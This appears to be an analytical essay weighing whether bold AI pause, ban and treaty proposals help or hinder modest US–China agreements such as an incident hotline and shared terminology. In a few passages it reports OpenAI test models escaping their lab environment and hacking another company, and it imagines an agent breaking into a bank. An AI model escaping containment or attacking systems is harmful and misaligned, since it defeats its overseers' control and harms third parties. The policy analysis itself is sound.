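# Do bold AI pause and treaty proposals help or hinder modest US–China agreements?

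## The bold proposals and the modest measures

The United States and China are home to most of the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). Since 2023 campaigners, researchers and, lately, some of those companies have asked governments to pause this work, ban "superintelligence" (AI well beyond human ability), or sign a treaty with inspections. Washington and Beijing have agreed only to much smaller measures, none of which slows any company's research. People who want the two countries to cooperate disagree about whether the bold proposals make these modest agreements more or less likely.

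A *maximal ask* is a proposal for a far-reaching, usually binding limit on AI development. A *modest measure* is a narrow, usually non-binding step that needs little trust or verification. Some proposals have features of both, including one of the best-known of 2026.

### The maximal asks

The first bold proposal to reach a wide public was an open letter of March 2023, organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose it if the labs did not agree quickly. Kahn (2023), reporting for Fortune, counted more than 1,100 signatories, among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads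 of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The moratorium never happened, but many people still picture a flat halt for a set number of months when they hear "AI pause", and reporters have since described quite different proposals in similar terms.

In October 2025 the same institute, the Future of Life Institute, published the shorter and more drastic *Statement on Superintelligence*. After a brief preamble, its single sentence calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so the ban does not appear to cover today's products. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed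 the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the first signatories. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatories.

The ban has no end date, and the statement does not specify who would enforce it or who would certify that scientists agree. The second gap would be hard to fill. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Finke surveyed treaties on arms and the environment, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit terms mostly cover a state that wants to leave early. A panel of experts could rule on safety, but governments might weigh the risks differently, and companies with money at stake would work to satisfy the wording of any test whether or not the danger had passed. Finke suggests a fixed period, after which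 a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. The limits would cap the computing power used in training, as in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Finke points out that even a low cap is not a pause, since better data and algorithms would keep improving the models.

Anthropic, a leading AI company, published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, on 4 June 2026. Most of the paper is evidence that AI already speeds up AI development. For example, Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. Favaro and Clark are concerned that this leads to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design and build their own successors without people. In a short and heavily hedged policy passage, they write that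 the world would be better off with "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier. If systems existed for checking that others had stopped, they "expect" that Anthropic would slow down or pause, provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

That is a forecast of the company's behaviour under two demanding conditions. Several well-resourced labs in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Somebody would also have to settle what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Favaro and Clark leave all of this open, so their proposal has no set duration. They acknowledge that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, that whoever cheats could gain the lead, and that verification regimes like the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear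 Forces Treaty took decades to build. They write that a single lab could pause tomorrow, but that this would mainly change who is in front.

The headlines left out most of this. Fortune's headline for Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026) described the company as urging "a global pause on development". Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) opens the same way but later correctly describes the proposal as conditional and collective.

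The slip matters because the unconditional version is easy to rebut. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a paper from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's public rebuttal of 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is a serious objection to a halt by American labs alone. As a reply to what Favaro and Clark wrote, it is only a prediction that Chinese labs will never meet the condition, in which case Anthropic would not have to pause either.

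The next proposal came from employees of the leading labs, who published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing frontier AI development, by coordination, so that safety work can keep up. The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped their lab environment and hacked another company, as CNN reported. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reprinted the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* on 29 July, when it had 1,224 signatures. By 2 August it had 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison. A little under half of the early signatories worked at Anthropic. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety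 slowdown* (2026).

The signatories want Washington to back international work on the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down now, although CNN reported that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of AI development. Mowshowitz thinks that leaving out a call to slow down made the letter possible, because people could sign without believing that the time to do so had come. Their reasons varied. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether slowing would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for it. His colleague Micah Carroll wanted the option of a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of MIRI, who wanted something far blunter, called the letter decent "by the standards of 2024".

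It seems right to count the proposal among the maximal asks, even though it bans nothing and its request alone is closer to a modest measure, a research programme with diplomatic involvement. The tools would be meant to restrain the whole industry in several countries at once, and both supporters and opponents treat the proposal as part of the push for a slowdown. However, because it includes no ban, any success it has is weak evidence that bans are useful.

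There is no such doubt about the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. Its two main parts are a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on "advanced" AI development, which would end once a new federal department has rules and a process for reviewing models. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is a lower bar than the 2025 statement's, which requires a system to "significantly outperform" humans at essentially everything. Individuals who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

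The bill's text may reach further. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile but detailed reading in a libertarian magazine, points to a clause on six "precursor" characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. It would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of them. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors themselves say that current models can automate research, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw what frontier labs are building today. The quoted wording makes that conclusion hard to dispute. Casar has since talked of a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which might attract some Republicans.

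The full bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, as the Associated Press noted in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Under its foreign-policy clause, the United States would have to seek international agreements against superintelligence and would use "policies such as export controls" to prevent its development anywhere in the world. A Chinese official could see the search for agreements as an invitation but the use of export controls as a threat.

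### The modest measures

Three small steps make up the other list.

An *incident channel* is a direct line by which two governments warn each other of serious AI accidents, thefts or attacks. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American lab and breaks into a Chinese bank. Officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from the United States and have to guess whether anyone had ordered it. A call might clear this up before they retaliate. The Center for American Progress calls its version an "AI red phone" and concedes that earlier hotlines between the two countries have a mixed history. As of December 2026, Washington and Beijing have agreed to an incident channel.

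In the nuclear statement of November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers only that decision. It is meant to reassure each side that the other will not let a machine decide on a launch in the hope of reacting faster. It still stands as a political commitment, without inspections or legal force.

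The other two measures depend on agreed terminology. An incident channel, for example, is of little use if the parties differ on what counts as an incident. Before the AI talks planned for September 2026, the state broadcaster China Central Television published a post that was widely taken as a signal of China's terms. It asked for a line between a "genuine security threat" and mere technological competition. The Center for American Progress urged Washington to take up the phrase "genuine security threat" and define it, narrowly at first. It also cited Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has noted that "loss of control" has many definitions in China. As of December 2026, the shared vocabulary consists mainly of glossaries by scholars from the two countries, which bind neither government.

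Those glossaries came from *Track 2*, which is what diplomats call talks between experts without official authority, such as academics, retired officials and sometimes company scientists. *Track 1* is official talks between governments. Experts in Track 2 can try out an idea with little risk because nobody has to defend it afterwards as national policy. But they cannot commit anyone to anything, so a glossary or draft hotline protocol from Track 2 matters only if officials adopt it.

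### Where the demand is made

All five maximal asks are *public asks*, meaning that outsiders made them in open debate. Sanders and Casar hold office, but they count as outsiders because they do not negotiate for the United States. A *tabled ask* is one that a government puts to another government in talks. Which arguments can be made about a bold proposal depends on which kind of ask it is, though people often overlook the difference.

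The claim that a high opening demand pulls the final deal upwards relies on *anchoring*, the effect of the first figure or demand in a negotiation on the final settlement. Anchoring requires a negotiation, and a petition with 71,390 names is not an opening bid to Beijing. No one with authority has offered to trade anything for it, and Chinese negotiators can ignore it without conceding anything. The *Overton window* is the range of policies that a politician can support at a given time without seeming extreme, and campaigners can try to shift it by talking in public, with no negotiator involved. If thousands of people demand a ban, a hotline may start to look like the cautious choice, even if no American diplomat ever mentions a pause.

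The reported American position before the September talks was modest. According to a Reuters report that the Center for American Progress quotes, Washington had floated the idea that American and Chinese labs should "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. The think tank found this inadequate. It wanted American officials to ask outright whether China was open to developing mechanisms for pacing, which would have raised the issue as a question rather than a demand. It also wanted a red phone, a definition of threats and a joint presidential statement. The Sanders–Casar bill, if passed, would go further by requiring American officials to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Altman took a more private route, discussing the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials, according to Axios. Such lobbying is not itself a negotiating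 proposal, though it may change what a government later proposes.

### The question

To judge whether bold proposals help or hinder, we have to compare what happened from 2023 to 2026 with what would have happened without them, given the same governments, the same dispute over chips and the same accidents. Without the bold proposals, the two governments might have agreed to each modest measure earlier or later, in a stronger or weaker form, or not at all. They might also have agreed to it at about the same time and in the same form, in which case the bold proposals made no difference. This last possibility deserves more attention than either camp gives it.

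Nobody can observe what would have happened without the bold proposals, and the order of events is weak evidence of their effect. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke out in July, the employees' letter followed within days, and by late August Bessent was previewing AI guardrails as a subject for talks with China. The letter may have contributed to that official interest, but the incident could have alarmed officials by itself. It probably also helped to recruit signatories, in which case support for the letter and official interest would have risen together even if neither affected the other. The dates do rule out some effects. The nuclear statement of November 2024 came before four of the five maximal asks, so only the fifth, the 2023 letter, can have helped or hindered it.

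## The case that bold proposals make modest agreements easier

Supporters of bold proposals often say that calling for a pause or a ban "shifts the Overton window". *Explaining the Joke*, an essay in favour of pausing AI, describes fringe groups as a radical flank "giving moderates more room to work". People use this language to make at least four different claims. A campaign might free politicians to say what they already believe. It might make a hotline seem moderate compared with a ban. A government might open talks with a large demand and settle for less. Or the small measures might be the first steps of the large plan, so people working on the plan also work on them. Each claim could be true without the others, and each would produce different evidence.

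### Freeing officials who already agree

Joseph Overton, senior vice president of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, devised the Overton window in the mid-1990s. According to the Mackinac Center's *What Is the Overton Window* (2025), he wanted to explain to potential donors how an organisation that neither fights elections nor votes on laws could still affect policy. He arranged the options on an issue along a line from least to most government interference, and the window was the part of the line open to politicians. Colleagues named the idea after him when he died in 2003.

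The original theory of the Overton window supports campaigners' bold demands less than they usually assume. The Mackinac Center calls politicians "more followers than they are leaders" and holds that the window moves mostly through slow changes in social norms. Its example is the campaign against drunk driving that Candace Lightner began in 1980, which took decades. Anyone whose idea lies outside the window should expect to build support from the ground up. The claim that an extreme demand makes the next most extreme one acceptable is a separate idea, and the Center says in *Lehman Talks Overton* that people often use the term "Overton window" incorrectly.

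Decades would be far too slow for AI, but the economist Timur Kuran gave a reason why opinion might sometimes move much faster. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he asked why revolutions surprise even their leaders. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure, and Ayatollah Khomeini privately doubted that anyone could topple him. Kuran's explanation is *preference falsification*, in which people who want change hide that wish in public as long as the opposition looks weak.

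In Kuran's model, each person has a private preference x, from 0 (keep the present order) to 1 (replace it), and expects a share S of the public to side with the opposition. Backing the government is worth f(1 − S) + N(1 − x), and backing the opposition is worth F(S) + N(x). Here f and F are the social rewards of belonging to each camp, which grow with its size, and N is the comfort of saying what one believes. A person joins the opposition once the second sum exceeds the first. As S rises, this happens at lower values of x, so each convert makes it easier for someone slightly less convinced to follow.

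Suppose that five senators privately favour limits on AI. The first will speak up alone, the second will speak only if one other person does, and the rest need two, three and four others. Each senator who speaks prompts the next, so all five end up speaking. If the second senator instead needs two others, the first speaks and nobody follows. An observer concludes that the Senate doesn't care, although private opinion has hardly changed. On this theory, a campaign matters if it adds the one extra voice the second senator needs, because the rest then follow.

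PauseAI, an international campaign group, argues that its campaign for a pause also helps more modest measures. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes say that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. Fournes, who used to work in finance, compares such politicians to fund managers, who keep their clients if they lose money when everybody else does but go broke if they lose it alone. Visible support from voters would make it safer for politicians to take up concerns about AI, because others would be doing the same. Da Rui and Fournes think this support would help "any serious safety policy, not just a pause".

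MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, by Nate Soares, reports a similar gap in the US Congress, where members praised Soares's forthcoming book on extinction in private but none would endorse it publicly. Of about seven national security professionals whom Soares and his co-author approached, five praised the book strongly. Soares also describes a dinner with an elected official at which the other guests, urged to speak their minds, offered only a remark about AI helping Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping everyone out was a much bigger worry, and that it could start within three years. Soares concludes that people who fear AI should say so plainly and often, because listeners notice embarrassment and take their cue from it.

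This is some evidence of preference falsification, but politicians may also exaggerate their concern in private, because they lose nothing by telling an anxious author that the danger is real. Soares has heard this objection and replies that the details of such dinners are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge whether the politicians were sincere.

Holly Elmore, who organises PauseAI US, argues from the speed of change. In 2000, Elmore, in *Overton window shift amnesia*, recalls, almost no older person in Elmore's circle supported gay marriage, and most have since forgotten that they ever objected. Elmore thinks AI is following the same course, only faster, and lists four things that AI safety experts in Berkeley thought hopeless or wrong about three years earlier:

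- The public would not treat AI danger as a pressing issue. Americans now rank it above abortion or guns, by Elmore's account.
- Extinction was too "weird" for mainstream politics. Mitt Romney, a former senator and presidential candidate, has called it "our highest and most urgent national priority".
- Governments could not stop technical progress. The White House used export controls to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable.
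- Stopping AI was morally wrong. A former White House AI adviser, who in 2025 wanted to "let the private sector cook", endorsed a passage saying that development should stop at once if the companies' direst warnings are true.

The last example is weak, because somebody who thinks the warnings are false could still endorse that passage. Romney had already written an AI safety bill while in the Senate, so this was not a sudden admission either. The action against Fable is the strongest example, because a government halted access to a frontier model, for weeks according to the Center for American Progress. But the think tank says Washington turned towards control because reality had "mugged" the administration. Elmore has shown that opinion can move quickly, which is relevant to claims that a pause is impossible, but this does not establish that campaigners moved it.

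Kuran himself gives reasons for caution. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), which he wrote with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes how public alarm about a risk feeds on itself. Some people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it (an informational cascade), and some profess it to protect their standing (a reputational cascade). Activists try to start such cascades, but a striking event generally triggers them. Kuran and Sunstein credit these campaigns with overcoming public indifference to neglected problems, but also blame them for scares about minor risks and for bad regulation. They want civil servants better insulated from mass pressure. A cascade about AI might produce a hotline, but it might equally produce a badly drafted ban or a measure aimed at data centres.

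The argument also has a gap when applied to modest measures. A US–China hotline for emergencies involving a runaway AI is already politically acceptable, so few American politicians need courage to support one. They might lose votes by looking soft on China, and a campaign about the dangers of AI would not obviously change that. The campaign could still lead officials to give the subject higher priority, a smaller but perhaps more realistic effect. It also works by influencing voters, and Da Rui and Fournes have contacts in Asia but no organised presence there, so for now their pressure reaches only the American side.

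If many officials privately agree but stay silent, anonymous surveys of legislators or their staff should show more support than the public record does, even before anyone speaks out. Officials should then speak out one after another, citing voters or colleagues who spoke first, and some should start pressing for a US–China channel or joint statement. Explanations put together afterwards are weak evidence, since Kuran warns that almost any writer can explain why a revolution had to happen once it has happened. A series of declarations in a quiet month would be much better evidence than one in the weeks after an AI escapes from a laboratory, because the escape itself could have changed officials' minds.

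### Looking moderate by comparison

A simpler argument relies on contrast, and it doesn't require anyone to warm to a ban. People judge a proposal partly by comparing it with the alternatives, so a hotline may seem cautious when the alternative in the news is twenty years in prison for building superintelligence. In the comments on *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, one reader wants both PauseAI and groups that ask for strict regulation, with PauseAI as the "outrider" at the extreme.

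Another reader objects that an indefinite pause is itself a moderate, centrist position. Da Rui and Fournes also call their protests "mainstream-coded" and leave the rebellious role to groups that draw on general hostility to AI. Nobody wants to be the extreme, which is awkward for the argument. A ban makes a hotline look moderate by contrast only if the audience finds the ban extreme, but campaigners spend most of their effort trying to make it look normal. The better they succeed, the less a hotline gains from the comparison. A campaign could perhaps normalize the ban and help the hotline by contrast at different times or with different audiences, but it cannot fully do both with the same people at once.

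The distinctive sign of contrast would therefore be that support for the hotline rises while support for the ban stays flat or falls. We would also expect officials defending the hotline to present it as the sensible alternative. Treasury Secretary Bessent argued against a pause in September 2026, weeks before he was due to lead the American delegation, but his quoted remarks offered no smaller measure in its place. Experiments can isolate contrast by showing the extreme proposal to only some participants, but Bessent's case has no such comparison group.

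### Opening high and settling for less

Anchoring happens within a negotiation. A high opening demand leaves room for a concession, which encourages the other side to make one in return. Suppose Washington proposes a verified cap on the computing power used to train models, Beijing refuses, and they settle on giving each other advance notice of very large training runs. If Washington had opened by asking for notice, it might have gotten only a promise to stay in touch.

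Anchoring could affect the terms of a hotline, though it is less clear how it could affect whether one exists at all. Governments could haggle over which incidents to report, how fast to reply, and whether to name the company involved. MIRI's draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has comparable terms. It would require a country that receives a complaint about a possible breach to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this clause, allows ten days for the explanation. If a government asked for replies within 36 hours and settled for a week, it would have gained something from asking.

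Evidence for this effect would have to come from the negotiating record. It would have to include a large demand, counteroffers that moved in response, and a final text closer to that demand than a low opening would have produced. Outsiders may not see that record for years. The reported American opening position for September 2026, that laboratories should police themselves, was so weak that it could hardly have led to stronger terms.

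A public demand can affect a negotiation indirectly. An American official could tell Chinese counterparts that Congress is impatient and that a modest deal now might head off the Sanders–Casar bill and its export controls. This would be a warning about the alternative to a deal rather than an anchor, and it would work only if the Chinese side believed the bill could pass. Given the bill's poor odds in Congress, they probably would not. If an official had tried this anyway, accounts of the talks should mention the bill.

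### The small steps as the start of the large plan

The remaining argument does not depend on psychology. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty whose end point is extremely restrictive. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used. It would also require monitoring of runs above 10^22 operations and place any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility. As a last resort, members could attack facilities that were building superintelligence. An appendix describes how two governments might move from their current position to that end point.

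| Stage | What the United States and China would do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Issue a joint declaration by the two leaders; promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or election systems; begin research on verification |
| 2 | Open secure channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials; exchange yearly confidential disclosures on the most consequential systems; give advance notice of very large training runs |
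| 3 | Negotiate the ban on large training runs and the controls on chips; test ways of checking what chips are doing |
| 4 | Put the full agreement into force |

Two further stages cover solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence safely. The limits on training come after the declarations, disclosures and hotlines, so anyone who wants the treaty has a reason to want the hotlines first. Scher and colleagues also put AI hotlines between the two governments on a separate list of things to do today. They accept that the political will for the full agreement does not exist, but think there might be enough for measures that build towards it, as earlier arms control agreements did.

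They also call the sequence "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation", so it shows how modest and ambitious steps could fit together more than it plans how to achieve them. The steps recommended for today also have mixed appeal for Beijing, since alongside the hotlines they include keeping the production of advanced AI chips in a small group of countries. And so far the plan has borrowed from diplomacy rather than contributed to it, as its first stage builds on the 2024 nuclear statement.

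The Center for American Progress proposed a gentler version of the same route in September 2026. It expected no treaty from that month's dialogue and asked only that the two governments begin to talk about pacing. American officials would open with a technical briefing on the July break-in by OpenAI's models and take questions from the Chinese side. The red phone is the first of the proposal's five deliverables, which also include the definition of threats and the presidential statement. The other two are a working group of officials, scientists and companies, with a date for its next meeting, and a joint declaration that both countries should publish their research on alignment (keeping AI systems to their intended goals) and control (keeping people in charge of them).

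The think tank argues that Beijing might agree out of self-interest, because the Communist Party wants above all to stay in power and a rogue AI could threaten that. It supposes that Chinese leaders feel able to manage their own laboratories and worry more about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. It also argues that the publishing commitment could be worth keeping even if China broke it, because safer Chinese models would benefit Americans too.

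This is probably the best example of a bold public demand and a modest measure appearing in one document without conflict. The report cites the laboratory employees' letter on pacing as a reason for urgency, then recommends a red phone. It also says that important groups may not take pacing seriously until a government calls it at least a possibility, which makes a small official step useful to the larger cause. But a think tank alarmed by the July incident would quite likely have asked for a red phone anyway. For the treaty plan to deserve credit, the agreed measure should include something specific to it, such as a threshold for notifying training runs or a working group whose remit includes pacing, and the plan's later steps should follow. If officials who reject a treaty agreed only to a phone line, the treaty plan would not be needed to explain their agreement.

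### Pausing only when a trigger is met

Many people who dislike an immediate pause would accept a conditional one. Companies would continue development until a model reached an agreed level of danger, such as being able to copy itself and survive without human help, and would then stop until they could show that it was safe. Nobody would have to give up anything now, and people who think the danger is remote could sign because they expect no model to reach that level. Safety researchers could also study more capable models in the meantime.

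A conditional pause also depends more on the modest measures than other kinds of pause do, because it needs shared tests, a shared vocabulary and a way to tell the other side that a model has crossed the line. The Center for American Progress makes this link explicit by describing a "genuine security threat" as one that would require steps to pace the frontier. Meeting the definition would therefore trigger those steps. This could give both governments a reason to write the definition, but it could also make a glossary much harder to agree on. Diplomats who would readily define "loss of control" for reference will fight over each word if the definition might one day halt work at their countries' companies.

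Scher and colleagues reject waiting for a trigger before pausing, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability and the trigger may come too late. Once a dangerous system exists, governments must control every computer that could run it, as well as training. During the wait, chips spread and states may build secret facilities. These are good reasons to doubt that a conditional pause would work as safety policy, but they don't count against it as a source of modest agreements. The test for that is whether negotiators write triggers into their definitions and reporting rules.

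### Who should ask for what

Many defenders combine these arguments in a division of labour, in which campaigners make bold demands and officials seek modest ones. Da Rui and Fournes base their version on Bill Moyer, a strategist of social movements who thought that a durable movement needs four roles. Citizens treat the concern as normal, organisers turn it into a constituency, reformers draft policy and brief officials, and rebels force the issue onto the agenda. PauseAI sees itself as an organiser and policy groups such as ControlAI and MIRI as reformers. It asks for a pause because a movement cannot rally behind a hedged set of options. The reformers can then offer the same politician something easier to sign.

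MIRI is an odd choice for the quiet role in a division of labour, and Soares does not want one. In its essay, MIRI calls for plain speech, "perhaps especially" from people who work in AI policy, whom a division of labour would keep moderate. Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened it and the governor vetoed it. A friend of Soares who had helped to write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares thought it had been too timid. In his view, if its drafters believed that AI might kill everyone, a request for annual reports looked "fishy", and politicians took the bill for ordinary red tape on a young industry.

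Soares admits that one failed bill fits both readings, but the disagreement still matters for diplomacy. If the friend is right, an official who wants a hotline should avoid talk of extinction. If Soares is right, the official should explain that fear openly and then ask for the hotline as a first step. The Center for American Progress did something close to the latter. A division of labour between campaigners and officials also assumes that listeners can tell them apart, which is easier in Washington than from Beijing, and that the campaigners do not discredit their allies.

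### When small agreements displace large ones

Some people who want a ban fear instead that a hotline might give false comfort. If two presidents signed an agreement to set one up and newspapers reported that they had dealt with AI safety, pressure for anything stronger could fade. A hotline for reporting accidents may also wrongly imply that people will survive the accident. Scher and colleagues expect a misaligned superintelligence to be irreversible, so in their view a hotline would not help in the case they fear most.

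Delay would also make a treaty harder to enforce, by their figures. They estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year, so inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters of chips. A few years spent on modest confidence-building measures could therefore crowd out the treaty, because it might be unenforceable by the time governments were ready for it.

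So far there is little sign that modest agreements give false comfort. Most of the boldest proposals came after the nuclear statement, so it did not stop people from calling for stronger limits. But that is a weak test, because a promise about nuclear launches was never a plausible way to address superintelligence. The incident channel is a closer substitute for stronger limits. If it gives false comfort, we would expect politicians to start citing it as a reason to vote against those limits, and campaigners to find it harder to raise money and collect signatures.

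The fear that a modest agreement will displace a treaty is in tension with the staged plan, since a hotline cannot both lead to the treaty and replace it. Which happens probably depends on details that look minor at signing. Setting up a working group and a date for the next meeting along with the hotline commits officials to return to the subject, which they could otherwise regard as closed.

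## The case that bold proposals get in the way of modest agreements

Others fear that pursuing a treaty will keep the two countries from setting up a hotline. *Crowding out* is the loss or delay of a modest measure because a bold proposal used up the time, trust or goodwill it needed. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, mentions the idea briefly in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), where he writes that starting small could "avoid the pitfalls of setting unrealistically high goals at the start". He does not list the pitfalls, but readers can infer them from what he and others want from the AI dialogue that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open in May 2026.

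### An exchange instead of a negotiation

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander want US and Chinese officials with technical expertise to meet regularly and compare how each country tests models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and how it keeps models under control. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, that this dialogue "is not a negotiation at all", and the two sides would not trade concessions. Red lines and limits on releasing models might come up once the two sides have built some trust. Export controls and any plan for international regulation would have to proceed separately.

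One reason to avoid bargaining is that it can delay steps a government would have taken anyway. Suppose that testing whether new models can help someone make biological weapons gives Beijing a yearly benefit of 5, in reduced risk, and a yearly burden of 3. Its net gain is 2 a year, so it would start testing without a deal. Now suppose Washington hints that it would offer a concession in return for testing. If Beijing sees an even chance that holding out for a year will win a concession worth 6, waiting has an expected value of 3, which is more than the 2 it would gain by testing that year. So Beijing waits, and nobody tests the models that year. American officials could reason the same way about their own laboratories.

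Sheehan would also object to the bargain if it succeeded. AI safety keeps changing and takes sustained effort, and he thinks a government that works on it as a "half-hearted concession" will do it badly. If Chinese officials only want to trade safety for chips, he would walk away.

Sheehan calls his alternative "AI safety in parallel". Each government reduces risks because its own security requires it, whatever the other does, and the talks help both do it better. Some safety techniques also make a model more capable, so Sheehan proposes weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. A technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would be worth sharing even with an adversary. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards tend to assume there are none, so the talks would also show each side what precautions the other takes. This doesn't require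 trust. An American official can't take a Chinese counterpart's word that Beijing is testing for some danger, but can usually tell from a long conversation whether anybody there has thought hard about it.

MacCarthy and Schonander offer the 2024 nuclear statement as a model. In their account, each government already wanted humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. The two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

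Scott Singer, Sheehan's colleague at Carnegie, had argued for similar limits just before the May summit. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) wrote that a grand bargain bringing a broad détente in AI competition would be "neither realistic nor desirable". He wanted talks to begin with how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave before its release. Each side would keep to itself the prompts it uses to extract sensitive data and its specialist knowledge in fields like biology. Singer thought this conversation had become possible because China was investing more in safety. Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's.

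A Chinese scholar reached much the same position that month. Xiao Qian is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Calls for sweeping cooperation frameworks "may be unrealistic", writes Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, because trust is so low that each side can see even a well-meant proposal as a competitive move. (The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, reported her view without the "may".) Xiao lists four narrower steps:

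- technical exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety;
- joint or parallel exercises that rehearse a system failure or a misunderstanding;
- a dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks;
- ways to communicate about AI incidents, especially when nobody is sure who caused them.

By September, Xiao (2026) had suggested a more specific starting point for the last of these in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. The relevant agencies would name emergency contacts, who could later become part of a fuller crisis mechanism.

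The argument for exchange over negotiation is strong for testing, which a government has reason to do alone. It is weaker for an incident channel, which works only if the other side answers. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a line set up for such crises, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. The two governments have to promise each other who will answer, and on what subjects. MacCarthy and Schonander come close to this in suggesting "perhaps" a commitment to get in touch about urgent developments. So at least one of the modest measures needs a small negotiation, and the objection can apply only to bargains that are large or that tie unrelated issues together.

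MacCarthy's favourite precedent also combines expert exchanges with negotiated limits. MacCarthy's earlier commentary, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, recommended the example of American and Soviet experts who worked together on satellite monitoring and on-site inspection. But those were techniques for verifying arms control, so the experts had something to exchange largely because their governments were negotiating limits.

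Technical exchanges also carry risks. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that shared techniques could make China a stronger competitor or encourage it to put slightly safer but still unreliable systems into military use. RAND considers engagement on non-technical subjects less risky. Sheehan's 25-to-2 rule is a sensible answer in principle, but applying it would require estimating those percentages before the meeting.

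### The two authors that Brookings answered

MacCarthy and Schonander contrast their proposal with two they consider too ambitious. The first is from Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at President Biden's National Security Council. By their account, he wants the dialogue to aim for agreements that constrain China's AI development and, to a modest degree, America's.

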